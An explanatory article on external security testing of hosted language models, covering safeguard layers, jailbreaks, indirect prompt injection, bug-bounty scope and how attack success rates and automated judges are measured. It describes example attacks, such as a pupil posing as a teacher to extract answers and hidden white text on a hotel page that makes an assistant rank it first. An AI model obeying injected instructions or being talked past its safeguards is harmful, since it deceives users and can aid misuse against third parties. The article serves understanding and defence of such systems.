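# Security vulnerabilities of hosted large language models found by external testing

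## Hosted language models and who tests them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. That ability lets it answer questions, write code and operate other software. Most people use the leading models as hosted models, which run on the servers of the companies that offer them. These companies include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Users send messages and get replies through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's.

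A company that hosts a language model runs it on its own machines, so it can add filters, monitor users and quickly replace the model with a new version. External testers who want to know how well the system resists misuse can see little besides the messages they send and the responses they get.

External testing of a hosted language model can involve three parties. The provider trains the model and serves it. An application developer is a person or firm that builds a product on the model, such as a travel agency that puts a booking assistant on its website and pays the provider for each request. An external tester probes the model's security and works for neither of them. ChatGPT and Claude's own app have no separate application developer, since the provider builds the product too. An external tester who buys API access has the same technical access as the travel agency, including the same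 controls and error messages.

### The path of a request

When a traveller asks the agency's assistant which of three hotels is quietest, the agency's software adds a system prompt before passing on the question. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the traveller never sees. It might set the assistant's tone, the subjects it should avoid and the tools it may use. Providers also add system prompts in their own apps. Claude's apps start every conversation with one, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which some chats use when web search is off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

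The assembled text then goes through the first of the safeguards, which are measures against misuse ranging from filters to account bans. This first safeguard is an input filter, a separate program that estimates whether a request is harmful before the model answers it. Google's *Safety settings* describes five adjustable filters for the Gemini API, covering harassment, hate speech, sexual material, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters themselves. They act on the probability that a text is unsafe, not on how bad the harm would be. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching someone may score higher than one about a robot slashing someone, though most readers would think the slashing worse. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off unless the application developer turns them on, so two products on the same Gemini model may have quite different filtering.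 A second layer runs on every prompt and response, and customers cannot disable it. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes this layer as protection against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

The next safeguard is in the model itself, which the provider has trained to decline certain requests, often with the help of human ratings. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer. Filters are separate from this process. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, they act as a barrier, but "they don't directly influence the model's behavior". Whether a service has strict filters or none therefore doesn't show how readily its model refuses requests.

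An output filter checks the reply as the model produces it. On Claude 4 and later models, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) can stop a reply partway through, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. If OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its policies, it may run further checks before sending any of the reply, then either start sending it or send nothing, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*.

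Answering the hotel question may also require live information, in which case the model writes a structured request for a tool, such as a web search or a lookup in the agency's booking system. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle can repeat many times before the traveller sees an answer. Tools are where strangers' text enters the conversation and where the model's words lead to actions. Application developers bear much of the responsibility here. For products that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to compare each proposed tool call with what they have authorised, hold risky changes for a human to check, and keep logs. OpenAI treats the developer's review as separate from its own safeguards.

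Account monitoring works more slowly than the rest. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. To avoid cutting off a whole organisation because of one malicious user, OpenAI lets application developers attach a safety identifier, a stable code for the individual end user, to each request. OpenAI can then block only that user, but it currently has no way to lift such a block. A long run of harmful-looking requests can therefore change the conditions of an external test, because the tester's account may be restricted partway through.

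### What an outsider can observe

An ordinary outside user has what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls *query access*, the ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain its output. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, such a user may know the model's public family name but does not know the hidden prompts or the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. What else the user can see depends on how they access the model.

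| Stage | Through the API | In a chat app |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The tester writes it | Hidden, apart from what the provider publishes |
| Input filter | An error, sometimes with a reason | A notice or a missing answer |
| The model's own refusal | Ordinary text | Ordinary text |
| Output filter | A reply that stops, often with a label | A delay, a notice or withheld content |
| Tools | Every call that the tester's own software carries out | Whatever the app displays |
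| Account monitoring | Warnings, errors, lost access | A suspended account |

Even through the API, testers can misread what happened to a request. Google's error code "safety" can mean that a filter blocked either the request or the response, so a tester cannot tell whether the model had answered. Anthropic labels classifier refusals clearly but delivers them as successful responses, so a test program that counts only errors will miss them. Anthropic also advises application developers to retry refused requests on another Claude model, so that the end user never sees the refusal. An outside tester of such an application may get an answer from the second model and attribute it to the first.

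Users of chat apps get less information. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a slower reply may be the only sign of an extra check, and a notice about a check does not mean that OpenAI has found a violation. Outsiders do not see the thresholds, the internal flags or the staff who review them.

### Snapshots, aliases and the same name in two places

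A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that a customer can call by name. An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to chat-latest, the alias for the model used in ChatGPT, on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Each time, OpenAI recommended other models for products in regular use. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names with every release and promises two weeks' notice by email only for changes that would break customers' software. A test result that gives only an alias may therefore describe a model that is no longer available.

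A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names starting with the 4.6 generation, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is still a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that such dateless names can move to a different snapshot. OpenAI's gpt-5.6 also has no date, but it is an alias that sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol.

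Even a snapshot can behave differently over time. Anthropic keeps the weights constant, but it may change the software around them, including the request routing, the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word) and the safety classifiers. These changes matter little to most customers, but security testers are probing the classifiers too, so the same attack on the same snapshot can succeed one month and fail the next. Providers may also repair a model without renaming it. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised customers who worked with images to rerun their evaluations.

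The chat app and the API may also behave differently under the same model name. Sometimes the models themselves differ. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, ChatGPT was running a newly updated GPT-4o while the API name gpt-4o still pointed to a snapshot from August 2024. Even when the weights match, the app adds its own system prompt, and Anthropic does not carry changes to that prompt over to the API. OpenAI states that the cybersecurity safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex, its coding product. Safeguards and model access can also depend on the account. OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests for customers who have arranged for it to retain none of their data, and organisations approved for defensive security work can use models that others cannot. External testers therefore need to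 report the date, how they accessed the model and the type of account, along with the model's name.

### The external testers

Much of their work is called red teaming, in which people simulate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Providers also have their own red teams, which use the same method.

Some external testers are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce. The US center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* (Burg, 2026). Institutes like these sometimes get access that no customer has. CyberScoop gives the example of OpenAI models without any guardrails. By contrast, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO),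 which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok covertly for *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026. The public summary labels the four only as platforms A to D, so readers cannot match a finding to a product. Government testers often have to withhold such details because information that would let others check the work could also help an attacker.

University researchers tend to publish their methods in detail, which lets others repeat the work, but the provider may have retired the model by the time a paper appears. Nonprofit research groups such as FAR.AI publish in much the same way and may also work for providers, so it is worth checking who paid for a given test.

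Security firms usually sell testing, filtering or monitoring, so a report that a famous model failed is also an advertisement. The finding may be sound, but the firm had a reason to pick the attack and scoring that made the failure look large, so readers should check the method before the headline number. Some of these firms also offer scanning tools that application developers can run on their own products.

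In public competitions, an organiser such as the company Gray Swan invites anyone to attack a set of models and pays for successful attacks. A contest attracts far more people and ideas than a laboratory could by hiring. But contestants can focus on the easiest targets and copy attacks that have already won, so a contest's totals are a poor measure of how often an average attacker would succeed.

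### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections

Most of what these testers try falls into two categories. One is the jailbreak, an input that gets a user past the safeguards to obtain help the model should refuse. For example, a homework chatbot may be set up to give hints but never full answers. A pupil claims to be the teacher preparing an answer key, and the chatbot writes out the solutions. The user is the attacker, and the rules broken are those of the provider and the application developer. In serious cases, where the request concerns a weapon or a fraud, the person harmed is someone outside the conversation. NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack and calls the aim of getting around restrictions on a model's output "misuse enablement".

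In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The model reads a web page, email or file that contains instructions and follows them against the user's interest. In the example of the traveller and the three hotels, one hotel's owner has added an instruction to its web page, in white text on a white background, for any AI model to rank that hotel first. The assistant fetches the page, follows the instruction and recommends the noisiest of the three hotels. The owner carries out the attack without ever interacting with the assistant, and the traveller has no sign that anything happened.

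The trick works because the model receives the system prompt, the traveller's question and the hotel's web page as one run of text, and has to infer which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. NIST's *prompt injection* entry attributes the weakness to joining untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. Filters that look for dangerous subjects give little protection, since a request to rank a hotel first looks harmless and is an attack only because of who wrote it.

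Writers do not strictly distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection, and an attacker could hide a jailbreak in a document. When a model reportedly "fell to prompt injection", it helps to find out first whether the attacker was the user.

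## What counts as a security vulnerability in a language model

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security policy, the rules about who may do what. For example, a bank's website should let customers see only their own accounts. If a customer can read a stranger's statement by changing a number in the web address, the site has a vulnerability. Other people can reproduce the flaw, it clearly breaks the rule, and a programmer can fix it by adding the missing check.

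A weakness in a hosted language model can count as a security vulnerability even if it doesn't appear every time. A model usually picks each next word partly by chance, so it may refuse a request and then answer the same request five minutes later. Some flaws in ordinary software appear only when two events happen to coincide, and security engineers still count them as vulnerabilities. But a claim about a model has to include how often the failure occurs.

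The policy causes more trouble because providers write it in prose. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into four groups, ranging from prohibited uses, such as ransomware, to benign ones, such as debugging. One group in between, "high-risk dual use", includes breaking into a network, which both criminals and hired security testers do. The difference is who is asking and what authorisation they have, and a conversation gives little proof of either. Anthropic therefore aims to block such work for everyone until it can better identify legitimate users. It also blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin. A user who gets one of these harmless requests past the filters has defeated a safeguard without obtaining anything Anthropic wanted to withhold.

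Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use a wider definition that covers any weakness in a language model system that someone can exploit or accidentally trigger, which would include an assistant's tendency to make up hotels. A narrower definition works better for judging external tests. It counts a weakness in a hosted model, or in the system around it, as a vulnerability if someone can use it within a realistic number of attempts to get a result that the provider or application developer forbids. Severity, meaning how much harm the result could do, is a separate question, although many arguments about whether something is a vulnerability are really about its severity.

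### Four kinds of failure

A headline about a hacked chatbot may refer to any of four failures. In a failed refusal, the model gives help it should withhold, as when the travel agency's assistant writes a fake invoice for a fraudster. In an unauthorised action, the model uses a tool without approval from anyone entitled to give it, such as cancelling a traveller's room because a web page contained an instruction to do so. In a data leak, someone receives information they should not have, such as another customer's passport number. An ordinary software flaw is a fault in the code around the model, such as the login page, and could just as easily occur in a system without a language model.

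A failed refusal is mostly for the provider to fix, through training or filters, but the travel agency can prevent many unauthorised actions itself by blocking any cancellation the traveller hasn't confirmed. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in one that can write to a database.

A break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 involved only ordinary software flaws. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron described it that September in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). They reported exploiting a memory error in an image-processing library and a misconfigured sign-in system to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach the company's internal code. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, they proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's main code repository. OpenAI confirmed a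 fix about 14 hours after their first report to the company and later paid them $6,500.

CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) describes a break-in in which researchers did not trick the model behind ChatGPT into anything. The case is therefore no evidence of how well that model resists jailbreaks, though the article presented it as adding to concerns about the vulnerability of leading language models. The researchers did use a model, Claude, to look for weaknesses in the image library. Because ChatGPT accounts can be linked to services such as GitHub, Slack and email, a stolen account could expose far more than old chats.

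### The argument that a jailbreak is a vulnerability

The argument has three premises:

1. The provider forbids certain kinds of help and has built safeguards to withhold them.
2. A jailbreak gets that help out of the system anyway.
3. A weakness that lets someone defeat a safeguard and obtain what it was built to withhold is a vulnerability.

The weakness behind a working jailbreak is a vulnerability. The jailbreak itself is, strictly speaking, an exploit, meaning an input that takes advantage of the weakness. The distinction matters when counting findings, because a hundred differently worded jailbreaks may all exploit one weakness.

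In serious cases, people rarely dispute the first two premises. The third depends on what security is supposed to protect. Traditionally, that is confidentiality, integrity and availability, which mean keeping secrets, keeping data and systems correct, and keeping services running. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session may damage none of these. On that view, they have broken the terms of use without breaching the system's security.

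Hashemi Natanzi and Tang extend the list of goals to include safety and agency control, their term for keeping a model within its user's intent and its permissions. With safety on the list, the third premise holds. In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute suggested that rewards for safeguard bypasses could help in the way vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Their suggestion supports treating jailbreaks like vulnerabilities in practice, though it doesn't settle the definition.

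### Objections and replies

Much of what jailbroken models produce is already public, and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) excludes jailbreaks that yield only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Such an answer gives an attacker little, but the same jailbreak may also work on requests whose answers are hard to find, which is why a universal jailbreak is dangerous.

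Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026, scores four things: how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many different tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. If the gain over existing tools is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is classed as informational. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so the scale measures severity but doesn't determine whether the safeguard failed.

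A language model can have a security vulnerability even if its reply hurts nobody until the user acts on it. Ordinary security applies the same standard. If a pharmacy's ordering system releases a restricted drug without a prescription, the system has a flaw even if the buyer never opens the packet. Harm often does depend on what the user does next, but less so once a model has tools. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note, a jailbreak in a connected assistant can lead directly to a command to send, write or execute something, without further human action.

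Providers' main objection to counting jailbreaks as vulnerabilities is that nobody can patch them. The July 2024 terms of OpenAI's security bounty excluded model safety issues because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The objection has a technical basis, since there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observe that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, which makes its flaws harder to pin down.

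In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for providers, so he has experience with such fixes but also stands to benefit from more outside testing. Even if they are too optimistic, a flaw that is hard to fix can still be a vulnerability. Spectre, a weakness in the design of computer processors that became public in 2018, had no simple fix either and was still considered a vulnerability. On Anthropic's scale, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to rate a jailbreak as more severe. The objection is stronger when applied to bug bounties, because a company that pays per bug must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same one.

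### Hard cases

If an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Someone with a simple program can make that many attempts unless the provider suspends the account first. They must also be able to recognise a success. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak gets a lower score for capability gain if an expert has to pick the few useful outputs from many useless ones.

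In indirect prompt injection, each time a victim's assistant reads the malicious content counts as an attempt. If assistants read a malicious web page a million times, a success rate of one in a thousand means about a thousand hijacked assistants. OpenAI's safety bounty would reject this finding because it requires such attacks to work at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but attacks that succeed far less often can still cause serious harm. Some limit on attempts is still necessary. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) reports that NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured, so without a limit every model would count as vulnerable. A single success that nobody can reproduce justifies more testing but does not yet establish a vulnerability.

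A plan assembled from public facts is harder to judge. For example, a stalker might get a model to work out a person's daily movements from years of public posts. A search engine could find each post, but sorting and dating them might take weeks. Whether the user could have produced the whole plan about as easily without the model is a better test than whether each fact is public, because the model helped by assembling the facts. If the user could not have done so, and the provider forbids such plans, the case meets the definition even though the answer contains no secret.

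When a chatbot gives forbidden help to anyone who asks plainly, it has a security vulnerability, even if nobody has attacked it. A bank that forgot to put a password on its customer records would also have a vulnerability, and one easier to exploit than most. This applies only to answers the provider forbids. If the provider has decided to allow an answer, critics may reasonably object to the decision, but the model has not malfunctioned. If a distressed user who wants no harm gets dangerous advice, the problem is better called a "safety failure" because no one is trying to defeat a rule, though the harm can be just as serious.

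### Where institutions draw the line

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and treats jailbreaking as a form of it. Other entries include the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency" (giving a model more tools or permissions than its job requires). The list also includes misinformation, which can occur without an attacker. OWASP wrote the list mainly to help application developers decide what to guard against, so a finding can match an entry without being a vulnerability in the model.

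NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's aim: making a system unavailable, corrupting what it does, extracting private information, or enabling misuse, as with jailbreaks. An attack can fit one of these categories and still fail against a particular model, so the taxonomy alone doesn't establish whether that model is vulnerable.

The institutions differ widely on leaks of system prompts. OWASP gives them a separate entry in its top ten, while Anthropic excludes them from its jailbreak scale. An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted reports of a leaked prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Google's test seems the most sensible, since a leak may harm many people if the prompt contains a password but harms nobody if it only asks the model to be polite.

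The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns identifying numbers to publicly disclosed flaws. Its definition of a vulnerability requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Prompt injection can meet that definition. In June 2025, for example, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that could let an outsider extract company data by sending an email. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text fits the definition poorly.

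Numbering vulnerabilities is also less useful for hosted models, because customers have no copy of the model to rebuild. By contrast, after the Hacktron break-in, Discourse, whose software runs OpenAI's help forum, published an advisory in which it told people running their own copies of the software to rebuild them.

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, show what providers treat as a defect. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme Google announced in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. But OODA Loop's description of the harms it covers starts with "rogue actions", such as a poisoned calendar event that could open a home's smart shutters, which is an indirect prompt injection. Google's earlier rules may explain this apparent contradiction, since they accepted injections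 that affected other users and excluded jailbreaks in a person's own session.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws in its systems and excludes adversarial testing of its models, though it invites jailbreak reports by email. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its standing safety bounty but occasionally runs campaigns for them. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of the programme's biological safety questions.

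| Failure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed refusal | Only in special campaigns | Paid for biological threats; unpaid for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Excluded; users report it in the product |
| Unauthorised action | Accepted if it could cause real harm | Not named in the 2025 policy | Accepted |
| Leaked data | Accepted, including OpenAI's own secrets | Accepted if a technical flaw causes it | Accepted |
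| Ordinary software flaw | Accepted in OpenAI's own systems | Accepted in Anthropic's own systems | Accepted |

Even in the simplest category, whether a flaw counts can depend on who owns the affected system. OpenAI told the Hacktron researchers that its bounty explicitly excluded testing of the forum, which Discourse hosts, and that the $6,500 it paid them was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side.

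The same preference for familiar flaws appears across the industry. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI-related issues in their policies. Of the policies that addressed each type of flaw, 90% accepted reports of traditional security problems, 71% accepted prompt injection, 45% accepted harmful outputs and 27% accepted jailbreaks. The paper also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most incidents involved harmful content.

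## What an attack success rate measures

A model's response to the same request can vary, so testers need to measure how often an attack works. Most use the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals achieved, or of attempts that succeed, according to a judge. A goal is one thing the attacker wants, such as an answer to a particular forbidden request, and an attempt is one try at getting it. The judge of whether a response counts as a success can be a person, a list of keywords or another language model.

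### Attempts and goals

The same test can give very different success rates per attempt and per goal. Suppose a tester picks 100 forbidden requests and tries each one ten times, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per goal is also 5% if the successes came from five requests that worked every time, but it is 50% if they came from 50 requests that worked once each.

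More formally, take *n* goals with *K* attempts at each:

- rate per attempt = successful attempts ÷ (*n* × *K*)
- rate per goal = goals with at least one successful attempt ÷ *n*

Many attacks make no further attempts at a goal after the first success. *K* is then the maximum number of attempts per goal, and the rate per attempt is successes divided by attempts actually made.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies usually report the attack success rate as the share of goals achieved, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. They also found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals achieved by trying every jailbreak on each goal, while others use it for the share achieved by the best single jailbreak.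 If three jailbreaks each work on a different third of the goals, the first figure is 100% and the second is about 33%.

What counts as one attempt also varies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports per-attempt success rates for automated attacks on three hosted Claude models. In one family of attacks, each attempt was a whole search in which a second model wrote many candidate prompts and dropped the weak ones. The success rate would have been different if it had been calculated per message or per dollar spent on messages.

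### From one attempt to many

If an attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the probability that all *K* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times. In every other case at least one succeeds, so the probability of success within *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

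If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the same attack has a 1% chance of succeeding in one attempt and about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 33% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are often not independent. In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns from each refusal when writing the next message, so later attempts may have a better chance than earlier ones. Account monitoring lowers the attacker's chances, since someone who loses access after 40 attempts cannot make the remaining 50. A provider may also change a filter partway through the test.

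A more common mistake is to put an average success rate into the formula. Suppose attempts at one goal succeed half the time and attempts at another succeed once in a thousand. The average is about 25%, for which the formula gives 94% after ten attempts. The actual rate per goal is about 50%, because by then the easy goal has almost certainly been reached and the hard one almost certainly has not. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, applying the formula to their average overstates the success rate for repeated independent attempts.

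Tests of hosted models show the same gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran indirect prompt injections for five malicious tasks against an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. From the one-attempt rate, the formula would have predicted practically 100%. The average also gave equal weight to sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files for ransom, so it was a poor guide to the damage an attacker could do.

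VentureBeat reports another case from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document of evaluations that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. Without extra safeguards, a prompt injection against an assistant operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. The formula gives 79% after only eight attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the average climbs so slowly. They used records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 requests, made against Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models and a small model from Meta. Each request on its own followed the formula. The average over requests, for the three hosted families, followed a power law instead:

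−log(average success rate) ≈ *a* × *K*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the kind of attack. A small group of requests with tiny chances of success holds the average down long after the other requests have succeeded. Meta's model had no such group, because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, and its average rose faster than a power law.

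Testers can use this pattern to forecast results for more attempts than they can make. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a limited number of attempts at each request and estimate how the chances of success vary between requests. In their model, the share of goals still unachieved after *K* attempts is roughly proportional to *K*^(−*b*). If 60% of goals were unachieved after 100 attempts and *b* were 0.4, about 24% would remain after 1,000. With 100 attempts per request, their forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The forecast holds only for the same attack, model, judge and kind of request.

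Feng and colleagues also compared two attacks on the hosted model GPT-4.1-mini. One had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but the other had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Which attack is more dangerous therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker will make.

### When the judge is wrong

So far the judge has been perfect. A real one makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some successes and counts some failures as successes. Three quantities describe the effect:

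- α, the true probability that an attempt succeeds
- TPR, the true positive rate, which is the share of real successes that the judge catches
- FPR, the false positive rate, which is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes

The rate a tester should expect to report is then

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If a well-defended model has α = 0.01 and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, then 10,000 attempts include 100 real successes, of which the judge catches 90. The judge also counts 5% of the 9,900 failures as successes, which adds 495. The tester reports 585 successes, a rate of about 5.9%, and about 85% of them are false. The better a model resists attack, the more failures the judge can miscount, so a judge that works well enough on a poorly defended model can be useless on a well-defended one.

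A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards:

α = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this correction recovers the true 1%. But if the tester believes the FPR is 0.04 rather than 0.05, the corrected rate is about 2.2%. When successes are rare, it is usually safer to have a person read every response the judge flags.

Repeated attempts at a goal make a false positive more likely, because each one gives the judge another chance to err. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it will count about 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 attempts at each, even if the model never gives forbidden help. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that testers should check a judge on the whole procedure, including the choice of the best response from many, as well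 as on single responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human raters. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and collected 6,642 responses that one automated judge had counted as harmful. Human raters agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round. Four other judges then rated a selection in which half the responses were harmful, and on average they did only slightly better than guessing. The selection left out all the plain refusals that the first judge had already sorted correctly, so the four judges would score better on a full set of responses. But their mistakes on the flagged responses are the ones that inflate a success rate.

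One attack in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first, because a single one may easily be a false positive.

Requiring several judges to agree keeps one lenient judge from determining the result, but it cannot remove an error that the judges share. Franco had five models from five companies rate the same 6,840 apparent successes against the hosted Claude models. The most lenient judge called 66.5% of them harmful and the strictest 20.0%. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five judges called it harmful. Between 15.5% and 93.8% of the apparent successes met that standard, depending on the attack and the model under test. In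 the audit of open-weight models, judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human raters.

### When two rates can be compared

A claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger, usually rests on comparing two attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft give two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate comparable quantities. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure the quantity it stands for.

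A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2. One attack varied the settings that control how the model picks its words and had a success rate of 89%. The other added an automatically optimised string of characters to the request and had a success rate of 31%. But the first attack generated 392 responses to each request, and a scoring program chose the most promising one to be judged, while the second generated only one. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The two rates therefore measure different things and don't show that the first attack was better.

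To measure how much the extra attempts had contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

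They then simply sent the same unaltered request repeatedly. With 50 responses each at a very random setting, 83% of 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model succeeded at least once. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, with about 50 attempts each, the best method reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. The figures are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges. Still, anyone who reports a new jailbreak based on many attempts should first show that it works better than repeating the unaltered request as many times.

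Measurement validity can fail because the test suite's supposedly harmful requests are harmless or because the judge makes mistakes. Using the same judge for both models does not correct for its mistakes. Suppose two models each give forbidden help in exactly half of all attempts, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the judge's true positive rate is 0.76 and its false positive rate is 0.16, so the expected attack success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On the second, they are 0.90 and 0.30, which gives 60%. The second model looks much less safe, although the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

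Such differences can arise when one model declines in an unusual way, such as with a long, polite answer that contains nothing useful. They also occur in tests of hosted models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the same jailbreak scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a fixed rule judged the responses. When a language model judged them, the scores were 64% and 36%, so Claude Haiku no longer looked like the safer model.

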